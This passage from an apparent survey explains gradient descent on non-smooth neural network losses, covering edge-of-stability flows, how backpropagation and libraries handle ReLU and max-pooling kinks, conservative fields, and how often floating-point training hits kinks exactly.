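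Kinks can start this process early. In the fully connected networks with ReLU and hardtanh, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levelled off, and the loss began to go up and down, while the sharpness was still somewhat below the threshold. They suggest that if some units switch on or off within a tiny distance, the Hessian describes the loss poorly even that close by.

A loss with one variable shows how large this effect can be. Take (1/2)Sx² + c|x|, where c is positive. Away from zero its second derivative is S, so the measured sharpness takes no account of the kink. Gradient descent alternates between a and −a if 2a = η(Sa + c), which gives

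a = ηc/(2 − ηS)

This oscillation persists at every S below 2/η, whereas without the kink it would die out. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the amplitude is 0.01c at S = 100, 0.05c at S = 180 and 0.5c at S = 198. If a network oscillates like this, the last term in the expansion will start to push the sharpness down before it reaches the threshold. That would explain both early effects, but no experiment has tested this.

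### Central flows

Researchers have since looked for a curve that gradient descent does follow at the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, propose the central flow, a differential equation for the average path through the oscillations. If they average the expansion above over time, the term in x vanishes and x² becomes the variance σ² of the oscillation. With one oscillating direction, the central flow is

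dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − (σ²/2)∇S(θ)

They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at 2/η:

σ² = −2⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²

This removes the part of the gradient step that would change the sharpness. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation becomes the ordinary gradient flow. If several eigenvalues reach the threshold together, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

The derivation of the central flow is heuristic, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested six architectures, including a convolutional network, a Transformer and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model. They trained the image networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and the sequence models on sorting short lists of numbers. Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the gradient flow after the threshold. The central flow was a worse approximation at large step sizes, after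 large spikes in the loss and often with cross-entropy. It applies only to full-batch training without momentum. With SGD on small batches, the sharpness does not settle at a value that can be predicted from 2/η.

They also checked whether an improved version of gradient flow would do as well. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin had proposed adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss to account for finite steps. This brought the flow slightly closer to gradient descent below the threshold, where the two were already close, but it failed at the edge of stability. Most of the difference between gradient descent and the gradient flow came from the oscillations.

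### From GELU to ReLU

Central flows require third derivatives of the loss, so the main tests left out ReLU. Cohen, Damian and colleagues investigated the effect of kinks separately by training networks with the activation

u·Φ(βu)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At β = 1 this is GELU, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. At β = 20 it differs from ReLU by less than 0.009 anywhere. The second derivative at zero is about 0.8β, so it rises from 0.8 to 16 over this range.

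The distance between gradient descent and the central flow grew faster at larger β, and the network's outputs also diverged more. Even at β = 20, the central flow accurately predicted the overall loss curve. It can therefore predict the loss well despite errors in the individual weights. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also report more generally that ReLU and max-pooling often make the approximation fail, and that it is unclear how best to measure smoothness.

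This is likely because the expansion treats the third derivative as roughly constant across an oscillation. The activation's curvature is concentrated in a region whose width is proportional to 1/β. Once a unit's pre-activation oscillates over a wider range than that, the derivatives at the centre of the oscillation are a poor guide to the gradients at its ends.

This is the most direct comparison so far of smooth and nearly kinked activations in this setting. It concerns the central flow, so it does not explain why the fully connected ReLU network left the gradient flow before the threshold.

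### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

Two models from 2026 replace the central flow's averaged oscillation with a line segment whose ends represent successive iterates. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) tracks the segment's midpoint and the square of its half-length, using the gradients at both ends instead of expanding around the midpoint. On a 3-layer fully connected network, a 3-layer convolutional network and a 2-layer Transformer, it was about as accurate overall as the central flow. It was more accurate on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two.

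Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the centre, direction and size of the oscillation with three equations. The size x obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so it grows above the threshold and shrinks below it. Edge Flow also reproduces the way the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles, which the central flow cannot do because it holds the sharpness at 2/η. Marion tested it on a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer.

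Neither model has a theory for losses with kinks. Marion assumes a loss with three continuous derivatives, and Regis and Chewi leave open how smooth the loss has to be. Their main experiments compare architectures without isolating the effect of a non-smooth activation.

Applying the equations to |x| anyway suggests that the choice between them matters. Gradient descent on |x| alternates between two points a distance η apart. For a loss with one variable, Rod Flow uses a segment whose squared half-length Σ changes at a rate of (η²/4)(g₊² + g₋²) − 2Σ per step, where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients at the two ends. On |x| both squares equal 1, so Σ settles at η²/4 and the segment has length η, which matches the distance between the two points. In Edge Flow the predicted oscillation dies out, because the sharpness of |x| is zero away from the kink. Using gradients from the two ends may therefore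 work better at kinks than using the Hessian at the centre, but this example is far simpler than a network.

### A ReLU network that converges above the threshold

For one very small ReLU network, there is now a proof of what gradient descent does with large steps. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study

f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g

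with inputs −1, 0 and 1. The two outer inputs have label 1 and the middle one has label −1, so no linear function of x can classify all three correctly. The loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) over the examples, where y is the label.

Every set of weights that classifies the data correctly satisfies |w| > |b|. If gradient descent starts in this region, it stays there when η ≤ |w|/2 at the start, or when η ≤ 1 and 2g < |w| + b. Both conditions allow step sizes above the stability threshold. The loss after t steps is then approximately 5/(ηt), and the weights (|w|, b, g) grow in the direction (2, 0, −1) whatever the step size. If the iterates instead reach b ≤ −|w|, both units are off on all three examples, and the loss can never fall below log(27/4), about 1.91.

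The hidden bias b tends to zero, where both units have a kink on the middle example. This happens through the sliding mechanism from the theory of gradient flow. The outer examples always push b up. The middle example has no effect on b when b is negative, but when b is positive it turns on both units and pushes b down more strongly than the outer examples push it up.

In the limiting formulas, if the two outer examples together push b up at speed 2p, the middle example pushes it down at speed 6p when b is positive. The net velocity of b is 2p when the ReLU is off and −4p when it is on, so a sliding flow needs a ReLU derivative of 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3. Gradient descent achieves this average because b is positive on about one step in three. It can therefore keep crossing a kink at step sizes above the threshold and still drive the loss to zero.

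Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, from some starting points, a very large step size causes a single spike in the loss, followed by an exponentially small loss within two to five updates. These proofs rely heavily on the network's symmetry. When the two units have separate input weights, the guarantee requires that η be at most 1 and that training start in a particular region around the limiting direction.

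### What smoothing costs

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation makes the gradient flow unique and gives methods such as the central flow the derivatives they need. In the experiments on 5,000 images, gradient descent also stayed close to the flow before the threshold in networks with smooth activations. But the activation has to be smooth on the scale of gradient descent's steps.

The softplus from the first section, with adjustable width γ, has maximum curvature 1/(4γ), which grows as γ shrinks and the softplus approaches ReLU. This curvature contributes to the Hessian of the loss, so a closer approximation to ReLU can require smaller steps.

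The earlier example has a single unit with weight w and inputs 1 and −1, both with target −1. With softplus, the loss has its minimum at w = 0, where the second derivative is about κ/4 + 0.42. At a step size of 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the minimum only if κ is below about 78. With ReLU and the same step size, it zigzags across the kink over a width of about 0.05. At κ = 78, the slope of softplus rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over a width of 4/κ, which is also about 0.05. In this example, smoothing removes the zigzag only if the rounded corner is at least about as wide as the zigzag, because gradient descent steps over a narrower corner much as it steps over a kink.

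In a larger network, rounding one convex kink adds a curvature of up to about (κ/4)(|δ|/m)‖∇z‖², where δ is the loss derivative at the unit's output, z is its pre-activation and m is the number of examples. A large dataset therefore allows a larger κ, although the curvatures add up where many rounded kinks overlap. Rounding a concave kink adds negative curvature of the same size, which does not push the curvature past the 2/η threshold but does push nearby trajectories apart.

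## What does backpropagation return at a kink?

Backpropagation applies the chain rule, substituting a fixed number for each derivative that does not exist. Inside a cell, the result is the gradient. On a kink, it is often a Clarke subgradient, but it can also be a vector unlike any nearby gradient, even at a point where the loss is smooth.

### The chain rule applied to a program

A computer evaluates the loss as a long list of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs, each of which uses results from earlier in the list. Backpropagation goes through this list twice. The forward pass computes and stores every intermediate value v_i. The backward pass starts at the loss and works out v̄_j, the derivative of the loss with respect to v_j, for each earlier value in turn:

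v̄_j = Σ_i v̄_i · ∂v_i/∂v_j

The sum runs over the operations i that use v_j directly. If computing the loss takes T elementary operations, then computing the loss and its whole gradient takes at most C·T, where C does not depend on the number of parameters. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work by Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, explains why. The method needs extra memory because the backward pass uses the stored values.

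The one-parameter loss (1/2)(ReLU(w) − 1)² has a kink at w = 0, where ReLU(w) = 0 and the error is −1. The backward pass would multiply this error by the derivative of ReLU at 0, but that derivative does not exist, so the software substitutes a number s and returns −s. If s is between 0 and 1, −s lies in the Clarke subdifferential, which is [−1, 0]. Gradient descent started at the kink stays there if s = 0 and leaves on the first step if s > 0.

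### What the libraries substitute

The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, gives a general rule for functions without a derivative. If the function is convex near the point, the library uses the shortest subgradient. An older version of the same PyTorch page adds the mirror-image rule for concave functions. For ReLU at zero the candidates run from 0 to 1, so the rule gives 0. Hardtanh is convex near −1 and concave near 1, and the rule gives 0 at both. Park, Chun and Lee report exactly these values in *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?* (2024). (This is a different Park from the one who studied benign overfitting.)

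TensorFlow also uses 0 as ReLU's derivative at the kink, according to *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025). JAX's built-in ReLU does the same.

Max-pooling departs from PyTorch's general rule of using the shortest subgradient. When k entries tie for the maximum, that rule would give each of them a derivative of 1/k. Park and colleagues state that PyTorch and TensorFlow give a derivative of 1 to only one of the tied entries. Boustany (2024) states in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* that automatic differentiation libraries choose the first one.

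| Operation | Where | Clarke subgradients | Value in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX |
| Hardtanh | −1 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 at both in PyTorch |
| Max-pooling | ties | weights on the tied entries that add up to 1 | 1 for one tied entry, 0 for the rest |

These conventions apply to individual operations, so two programs for the same function can return different derivatives at a kink. Writing hardtanh as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 gives a derivative of 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper one. When a = b, writing max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) gives the whole derivative to b, and writing it as a + ReLU(b − a) gives it to a.

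Boustany compares two PyTorch programs for the maximum of four numbers. At a four-way tie, backpropagation returns the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) for one program and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for the other. Boustany applies both programs to the numbers t, 2t, 3t and 4t and subtracts the results. The difference is zero for every t, but backpropagation computes its derivative at t = 0 as 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

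### How the chain rule fails

Two ReLUs are enough to make backpropagation wrong at a point where the function is perfectly smooth. For every x,

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

At x = 0 the first term contributes s. The second also contributes s, because the minus sign inside the ReLU cancels the one in front. Backpropagation therefore returns 2s, which is 0 for s = 0, 1 for s = 1/2 and 2 for s = 1. The true derivative is 1, which is also the only Clarke subgradient.

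Boustany gives an example where the function does have a kink:

2·ReLU(x) − (1/3)·ReLU(−x)

The function f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)/3 has slope 1/3 to the left of zero and 2 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval from 1/3 to 2. If s is the value used for the derivative of ReLU at zero, backpropagation returns 2s + s/3 = 7s/3. This is a Clarke subgradient only when s is between 1/7 and 6/7. The usual choice s = 0 gives 0, which is too small, and s = 1 gives 7/3, which is too large.

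No fixed value of s works for every program, although s = 1/2 works in both examples. The function ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is zero for every x, so its derivative at x = 0 is 0, but backpropagation returns −s² there. This is correct only if s = 0, whereas the first example requires s = 1/2.

The cause is that Clarke's chain rule is only an inclusion. For a sum of two functions it guarantees

∂(f + g)(x) ⊆ ∂f(x) + ∂g(x)

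In the first example, each term has the subdifferential [0, 1] at zero, so the right-hand side is [0, 2], while the left-hand side contains only 1. On either side of zero, exactly one of the two ReLUs is on, so the pair of slopes is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The right-hand side also allows pairs such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), which don't occur on either side. Backpropagation assigns a slope to each operation separately, so it can produce one of these pairs.

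### Conservative fields

Since the output need not be a Clarke subgradient, Bolte and Pauwels introduced a larger class of generalised gradients. A conservative field for a function f assigns a nonempty compact set D(θ) of vectors to each point θ. Its graph is closed, and along every absolutely continuous path it obeys the chain rule that defined path-differentiable functions, with D in place of the Clarke subdifferential:

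df(θ(t))/dt = ⟨v, dθ/dt⟩ for every v in D(θ(t)), at almost every t

The name "conservative" comes from an equivalent definition, in which the integral of ⟨v, dθ/dt⟩ around any closed path is zero for every measurable choice of v from the sets, much as a conservative force does no work around a closed loop.

The Clarke subdifferential of a path-differentiable function is therefore a conservative field, and Bolte and Pauwels prove that the convex hull of any other conservative field for the same function contains it.

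A wrong value can satisfy the definition. For example, let f(x) = x, with D(0) = {0, 1} and D(x) = {1} everywhere else. A path has velocity 0 at almost every moment it spends at zero, so multiplying its velocity by either element of D(0) gives the correct rate of change, 0.

Conservative fields can be composed using the chain rule. Suppose a network computes g(F(θ)), where F is one layer and g is everything after it, and both have conservative fields. As θ moves along an absolutely continuous path, so does F(θ), because F is locally Lipschitz. At almost every time, F(θ) has velocity J·dθ/dt for every matrix J in F's conservative field at θ. Similarly, g changes at the rate ⟨v, J·dθ/dt⟩ for every v in its conservative field at F(θ). Each statement can fail only on a set of times of total length zero, so both hold at almost every time. The product of any such v and J therefore obeys the chain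 rule along the path, even if no nearby point has that pair of derivatives.

The argument applies to each operation in the program in turn, and also to sums. Bolte and Pauwels conclude that the possible outputs of backpropagation form a conservative field for the loss. The software returns one element of that field.

**Why D equals the gradient almost everywhere.** If a(θ) is a vector chosen measurably from each D(θ), the change in f between two points on a line in direction u is the integral of ⟨a, u⟩ between them. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the slope of f in direction u is then ⟨a, u⟩ at almost every point of the line. This holds on every parallel line, so the exceptions have zero volume. Applying this to each coordinate direction shows that a equals ∇f almost everywhere. Bolte and Pauwels extend the result from one choice of a to all of D by using a countable family of choices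 whose values are dense in each D(θ). If f and D are definable, the exceptions lie on finitely many smooth surfaces of lower dimension.

The proof cannot simply apply the ordinary chain rule almost everywhere, even though each operation is differentiable at almost every input. An operation can receive an input exactly at its kink for a whole region of parameters. In ReLU(−ReLU(x)), for example, the outer ReLU receives exactly 0 for every negative x. Backpropagation still returns the correct derivative there, because it multiplies whatever slope the software uses for the outer ReLU by the inner ReLU's slope, which is 0.

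A point is critical for D if D(θ) contains zero, which can happen even where the loss has a nonzero gradient. Suppose a program computes (1/2)(x − 1)² but writes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = 0 the true derivative is −1, but backpropagation returns −2s, where s is the value it uses for ReLU′(0). With s = 0, gradient descent that starts at x = 0 never moves, although the loss is smooth there and decreases as x increases.

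A conservative field can have nonzero values even when the function is constant. Bolte and Pauwels give the example D(0) = {−1, 0, 1}, D(1) = [0, 2] and D(x) = {0} everywhere else, which is a conservative field for any constant function. Backpropagation also doesn't have to return zero at a minimum. At a local minimum or maximum, zero must lie in the convex hull of D(θ), but not necessarily in D(θ) itself. For |x|, for example, D(0) can be {−1, 1}, which contains the two one-sided slopes but not zero.

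If the loss and the field D are definable, however, the loss takes only finitely many values at points critical for D, including the false critical points. Convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent with backpropagation rely on this.

### What the errors look like

*The structure of conservative gradient fields* (Lewis and Tian, 2021) describes how far a conservative field can differ from the Clarke subdifferential when the function and field are semialgebraic, meaning that their graphs are finite unions of sets given by polynomial equations and inequalities. In this case, the space can be cut into finitely many smooth strata so that every element of the field is a Clarke subgradient plus a vector perpendicular to the stratum at that point. Conversely, any semialgebraic choice of such vectors is a conservative field if it is nonempty, locally bounded and has a closed graph, and if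 the strata fit together in a regular way, known as a Whitney stratification.

On a stratum of full dimension there are no perpendicular directions other than zero, so no error is possible apart from the choice of Clarke subgradient. On a surface, the error points straight across it. For example, if a program computes x + y as

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + y

then on the line x = 0 backpropagation returns (2s, 1) instead of (1, 1). The slope along the line is correct, and only the slope across it is wrong. The chain rule along paths therefore survives, for the same reason as with Clarke subgradients. At an isolated point every direction is perpendicular, so the output can be wrong in any direction. The strata also have to include surfaces like x = 0 in this example, where the program has kinks but the function has none.

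The description also limits where false critical points can be. If backpropagation returns zero on one of these strata, the loss must have zero slope along that stratum. In the example above, the slope along the line is 1, so backpropagation cannot return zero there for any value of s.

Lewis and Tian give their own example, the program (ReLU(−x) + x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs zero. They report that a TensorFlow implementation returns the derivative 1 at x = 0. This is consistent with s = 0, where both ReLUs contribute nothing to the derivative and the middle x contributes 1.

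### When the output is a Clarke subgradient

Many ordinary networks avoid these failures because they have biases. Park and colleagues prove results for networks whose smooth parts can include attention, normalisation and residual connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one). Below, "the batch" means the set of examples whose average loss the program differentiates. In full-batch gradient descent, this is the whole dataset.

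| Network | Batch size | Derivative used at kinks | Always a Clarke subgradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bias for every unit with a kink | 1 | any Clarke subgradient of the activation | yes |
| Separate or shared biases, no max-pooling | any | the same mix of left and right slopes throughout a layer | yes |
| Separate biases | 2 or more | different mixes at different kinks | no |
| No biases | 1 | any Clarke subgradient of the activation | no |
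| Shared biases and max-pooling | any | one winner at each tie | no |

For a batch of one example, the proof uses the biases to move every pre-activation off its kink. If the software uses the left or right slope at each kink, a small change to a unit's bias moves its pre-activation to the side with that slope. Changes in earlier layers also affect later ones, so Park and colleagues begin with the last layer and make the changes in each earlier layer small enough not to undo those already made. No unit is then on a kink, so backpropagation returns the true gradient. As the changes shrink to zero, these gradients converge to the vector that backpropagation returns at the original point, so that vector is a Clarke subgradient. If the software instead uses a value between the two slopes, backpropagation returns a weighted average of such limits.

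Adding biases to the earlier example gives ReLU(w + b₁) − ReLU(−w + b₂). With all three parameters at zero and s = 0, backpropagation still returns zero, but zero is now a Clarke subgradient, because making both biases slightly negative turns off both units and makes the gradient zero. The theorem therefore means that such a point is also critical in Clarke's sense, not that gradient descent can leave it.

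With two or more examples, one bias moves a unit's pre-activations on all of them in the same direction. This is a problem if the software uses the right slope at one kink and the left slope at another. PyTorch does so for hardtanh, since 0 is the left slope at −1 and the right slope at 1. Park and colleagues demonstrate the failure with the hard sigmoid, another line clipped at both ends, and hardtanh behaves in the same way. Let f(x) = hardtanh(x + b), with target 2 for the input 1 and target 0 for the input −1. The loss is

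L(b) = (1/4)(hardtanh(1 + b) − 2)² + (1/4)·hardtanh(b − 1)²

At b = 0 both examples are at a kink. If b decreases, only the first output changes, and if b increases, only the second does. In both cases the slope of the loss is (b − 1)/2, so the loss is smooth at b = 0 with derivative −1/2. PyTorch's convention gives 0 for both examples, so gradient descent from b = 0 would not move. Using the left slope at both kinks, or the right slope at both, would give the correct derivative.

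ReLU has only one kink, so any fixed s between 0 and 1 meets the condition in the second row of the table. That row also covers convolutional layers, in which many units share a bias. Park and colleagues name MobileNet V3 and ConvNeXt as image networks for which backpropagation always returns a Clarke subgradient.

Max-pooling breaks this guarantee because a shared bias moves all the tied entries together and cannot separate them. The counterexample is

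max(u + b, b) − max(−u + b, b) = u

At u = b = 0, both pools have a tie. If the software routes the derivative to the first entry of each pool, it returns (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0) for the parameters (u, b), while the true gradient is (1, 0).

Park and colleagues therefore add a condition that one can check at particular parameter values. For each layer, some change to its parameters must move every pre-activation on a kink to the side with the chosen slope and make the chosen entry win each tie. Tied entries with the same computed derivatives don't count, since it doesn't matter which of them wins. Finding the direction of such a change is a linear programming problem. In fully connected layers without pooling, it is enough that the layer's input vectors for the different examples are linearly independent whenever one of its units is on a kink, because the weights can then move each pre-activation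 separately. In the image classifiers that Park and colleagues trained, these conditions held at every step they checked.

### A limit of smooth gradients

For fully connected networks with biases, Dereich and colleagues describe backpropagation's output as the limit of ordinary gradients. They replace the activation A with continuously differentiable functions A₁, A₂, and so on. At each input, for all large enough n, A_n must equal A and the derivative of A_n must equal the one the software uses. A_n and its derivative must also stay bounded on every bounded interval. The gradients of the smoothed losses then converge at every θ, and the limit is the same for every such sequence. The theorem covers networks of any depth and losses over finite datasets.

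The theorem requires the derivative to be the slope from the same side at every kink. ReLU meets this requirement with s = 0 or s = 1, but hardtanh with PyTorch's convention does not. Even when backpropagation uses the left slope of the activation, it may not return the left slope of the loss. For example, the left slope of ReLU(−w) at w = 0 is −1, but backpropagation with s = 0 returns 0.

Dereich and colleagues also prove that the limits are limiting Fréchet subgradients. A Fréchet subgradient at θ is a vector g for which L(θ + h) is at least L(θ) + ⟨g, h⟩, up to an error that is negligible compared with ‖h‖ as h → 0. A limiting Fréchet subgradient at θ is a limit of Fréchet subgradients at points that converge to θ and whose losses converge to L(θ). For a locally Lipschitz loss, every limiting Fréchet subgradient is a Clarke subgradient, but there can be other Clarke subgradients because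 Clarke's definition also takes a convex hull. On any open set where the loss is continuously differentiable, the output is therefore the ordinary gradient.

This uniqueness holds for the gradient at each fixed θ but does not extend to the gradient flow. In the earlier shifted-softplus example, the smoothed derivative at the kink tends to 0, yet the limiting path can stay at the kink for any length of time before leaving.

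### Nesterov's exact calculus

According to Gasnikov and colleagues, Nesterov developed a chain rule that holds with equality, first in a 1986 preprint and then in 1987 publications, including a short paper with Boris Cherkassky. The rule makes the choices at different kinks consistent by using the same small movement of the parameters to decide all of them.

The user fixes an ordered list of directions s₁, s₂, …, s_n that span the parameter space. For each intermediate value, the forward pass computes a row of numbers containing the value itself, followed by its rate of change along each direction in order. At a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the first nonzero number in the row is positive and 0 if it is negative. If all the numbers are zero, the input's selected gradient is zero and the slope makes no difference. When taking a maximum, the software compares the rows in dictionary order, so a later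 number matters only if all the earlier ones tie. Nesterov's method is therefore called lexicographic differentiation.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at zero with the single direction 1, the row for x is (0, 1) and the row for −x is (0, −1), so the first ReLU is on and the second is off. The derivative is 1, which is correct because the function equals x. With the direction −1, the first ReLU is off and the second is on, and the derivative is again 1.

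A second direction matters when the first leaves a tie. Gasnikov and colleagues use the function

max(x₁, x₂) + |x₁ − x₂|

at the origin. Along (1, 1) both variables grow equally, so neither the maximum nor the absolute value can be decided. If the next direction is (1, −1), then x₁ becomes larger, and the result is (2, −1), the gradient on that side. If it is (−1, 1), the result is (−1, 2). The answer at a true kink thus depends on the list of directions, but for piecewise smooth programs it is always a limit of gradients at nearby points.

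One obstacle to using this method by default is the amount of computation it requires. Carrying k directions through a program of T operations takes time proportional to kT, and a full gradient needs as many directions as there are parameters. For the ReLU network with 656,810 parameters in the first section, this takes hundreds of thousands of times the work of evaluating the loss, whereas ordinary backpropagation takes only a small fixed multiple. Gasnikov and colleagues note that some combinations of forward and backward passes need less computation for piecewise smooth programs, once the choices at the kinks are consistent. But a library would still have to coordinate those choices across the whole program, instead of storing one derivative rule for each operation. The extra work would change the result only when an operation receives an input exactly at its kink.

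## How often does training land on a kink, and does the value chosen there matter?

In exact arithmetic, gradient descent from a random start lands on a kink of the loss with probability zero for almost every step size, so the derivative that software substitutes at a kink makes no difference. But computers round their results, and exact hits are common in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. These hits seem to have little effect on the trained network if the substituted value is an ordinary one, although the main study of ReLU initially reported a large effect.

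### The gap in the usual argument

A random starting point misses the kinks with probability one because they have zero volume. Practitioners often dismiss the problem for this reason, but the argument doesn't cover the points training reaches later, since a single update could send a whole region of starting points onto the same kink.

One weight is enough to show this. Let f(x) = ReLU(w·x), and take two examples: input 1 with target 0, and input −1 with target 1. The loss is

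L(w) = (1/4)·ReLU(w)² + (1/4)(ReLU(−w) − 1)²

Its slope is (w + 1)/2 for w < 0 and w/2 for w > 0, so it has a kink at w = 0, where the slope drops from 1/2 to 0. With step size 2, gradient descent from any positive w lands exactly on the kink after one step, because w − 2·(w/2) = 0.

The rest of training depends on s, the value the software uses for the derivative of ReLU at zero. Backpropagation returns s/2 at w = 0. If s = 0, w stays at 0 forever and the loss remains 1/4. If s = 1, the next update moves w to −1, where the loss is zero.

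At any other step size, w doesn't land exactly on the kink. With η = 1.9, for example, each update multiplies a positive w by 0.05, so w approaches the kink but never reaches it.

A proof therefore has to show that the update θ ↦ θ − η∇L(θ) is non-singular, meaning that it never sends a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume. If the starting point has a probability density and the update is non-singular, every later iterate has a density too. Each iterate then misses the kinks with probability one, and so does the whole run, because it has only countably many steps.

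### Why almost every step size works

Inside a cell, the derivative of the update is the matrix I − ηH(θ), where H is the Hessian of the loss. The determinant of this matrix is the product of 1 − ηλ_i over the eigenvalues λ_i of H. Where the determinant is not zero, the update is locally invertible and cannot map a small region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. In the example above, the Hessian is 1/2 for every positive w, so the determinant is zero for all of these w when η = 2.

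At a fixed θ, the determinant can vanish only when η equals 1/λ_i for some i, so there are at most as many bad step sizes as parameters. The set of bad pairs (θ, η) therefore has zero volume. By Fubini's theorem, for almost every η, the set of bad θ also has zero volume, so the update is non-singular. This argument only requires the loss to be twice continuously differentiable near almost every point.

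In *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions*, Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman (2021) prove that if the starting point has a density and a finite mean, then for almost every step size, with probability one, both the sampled loss and the average loss are differentiable at every SGD iterate. Two runs with the same start, step size and batches are therefore identical, whatever values they use at kinks. The result requires a smoothness condition that definable losses meet, so it covers ReLU, hardtanh and max-pooling.

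The random start is essential. Bianchi and colleagues give an example that amounts to splitting the previous section's x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) into two equally likely losses, 2·ReLU(x) and −2·ReLU(−x). The average loss has slope 1 everywhere, but SGD with s = 0 never moves if it starts at x = 0.

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, prove that the gradient descent map is non-singular for almost every step size in networks with fully connected, convolutional or softmax attention layers. The activation functions must be piecewise analytic, meaning that each piece has a convergent power series around every point, and the loss on each example must be analytic. They show how non-singularity can fail at a particular step size using a loss that equals θ² outside the interval from −2 to 2 and has a local maximum at 0. With η = 1/2,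 every starting point outside the interval moves to the maximum in one step and stays there.

They leave the case of recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights several times, as a conjecture. For definable losses, the result of Bianchi and colleagues already settles this case, because its condition depends on the smoothness of the loss and not on the architecture.

The theorem covers almost every step size, but the exceptions can include round numbers such as 1. Suppose all the hidden units of a network are off on every example, so its output is just the output bias b. The squared loss then has curvature 1 in b, and a step size of 1 sends b exactly to the average target, which maps a whole cell onto a surface. This surface need not be a kink, but the theorem no longer rules that out. Neither paper proves the result for Adam.

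### Exact zeros without rounding

The theorems concern kinks of the loss, but a ReLU or max-pool inside the network can still receive an input exactly at its own kink. This can happen because the initialisation is not fully random, or because the input stays at the kink throughout a region of parameter space.

Many initialisation schemes draw the weights at random but set the biases to zero, so the starting point has no density in the full parameter space. If the input to a first-layer unit is all zeros, as it may be for a black patch of an image, the unit's pre-activation is exactly zero whatever its weights are.

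For example, suppose f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x + b) starts with b = 0 and is trained on input 0 with target 1. The output is 0, and backpropagation gives a gradient of −sv for b and zero for v and w, where s is the value used for ReLU′(0). With s = 0, no parameter changes, so the loss stays at 1/2 whatever the initial v and w. With s = 1, the first update changes b to ηv. If v is positive, this turns the unit on and the loss begins to fall, but if v is negative, it turns the unit off. In a larger dataset, other examples usually move the bias away from zero on the first step, so the choice of s matters only briefly.

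A similar coincidence can happen deeper in the network. If every unit in a layer is off on some example, the next layer receives only zeros, and its pre-activations equal its biases. If the first layer's n units have independent, symmetric random weights and zero biases, they are all off on a given nonzero input with probability 2^(−n), which is 1/8 for three units and negligible for hundreds.

If the next layer has no biases, its pre-activations stay at exactly zero throughout an open region of parameter space. This is harmless, as with ReLU(−ReLU(x)) in the previous section, because backpropagation always multiplies s by zero. The gradient of a bias doesn't include this multiplication by zero, so zero-initialised biases are the exception.

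Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar must handle this case in their proof. Where a layer's output is zero throughout an open region, the next layer's output is constant there and therefore smooth. Where the layer's output is nonzero, a small change in the next layer's weights moves the pre-activation off the kink, so the set of weights that put it exactly on the kink has zero volume.

Max-pooling after ReLU often produces ties among zeros. These don't matter either, because the derivative goes to a unit that is off, whichever entry is chosen. A patch of identical pixels can also give neighbouring positions the same positive value, whatever the weights. In the first convolutional layer, all the tied entries then have the same gradient with respect to the filter, so the choice again has no effect in exact arithmetic.

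### How often rounding produces a hit

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, so a pre-activation that would be tiny in exact arithmetic can come out as exactly zero. Rounding can also make training land on a kink that it would only approach in exact arithmetic. In the one-weight example with η = 1.9, a weight that starts at 1 becomes too small for a 32-bit number after about 35 steps, and the computer stores it as zero.

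Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, noticed such a hit while training a fully connected network on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The network had hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 units. They trained it once with s = 0 and once with s = 1, using the same initial weights and the same batches of 128 images. They drew the step size at random between 0.01 and 0.012, in keeping with the theorem. As a control, they repeated the s = 0 run, and it matched the original exactly.

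The weights for s = 0 and s = 1 were identical until iteration 65, when a pre-activation in the first hidden layer was exactly zero and the weights suddenly separated. In most batches the smallest pre-activation was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ in absolute value, roughly the scale of 32-bit rounding. With 64-bit numbers, the runs stayed identical for many epochs (passes through the data). Bertoin and colleagues report similar results with ReLU6, which clips its input to between 0 and 6 and so has two kinks, like hardtanh.

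To estimate how common such hits are, they then drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and compared the gradients for s = 0 and s = 1 on all of MNIST. At 16-bit precision, every set of weights gave different gradients on at least one batch. At 32 bits, 40% of the sets did, and at 64 bits, none did. The proportion at 32 bits rose with the number of images and with the width and depth of the network, but the batch size had no significant effect.

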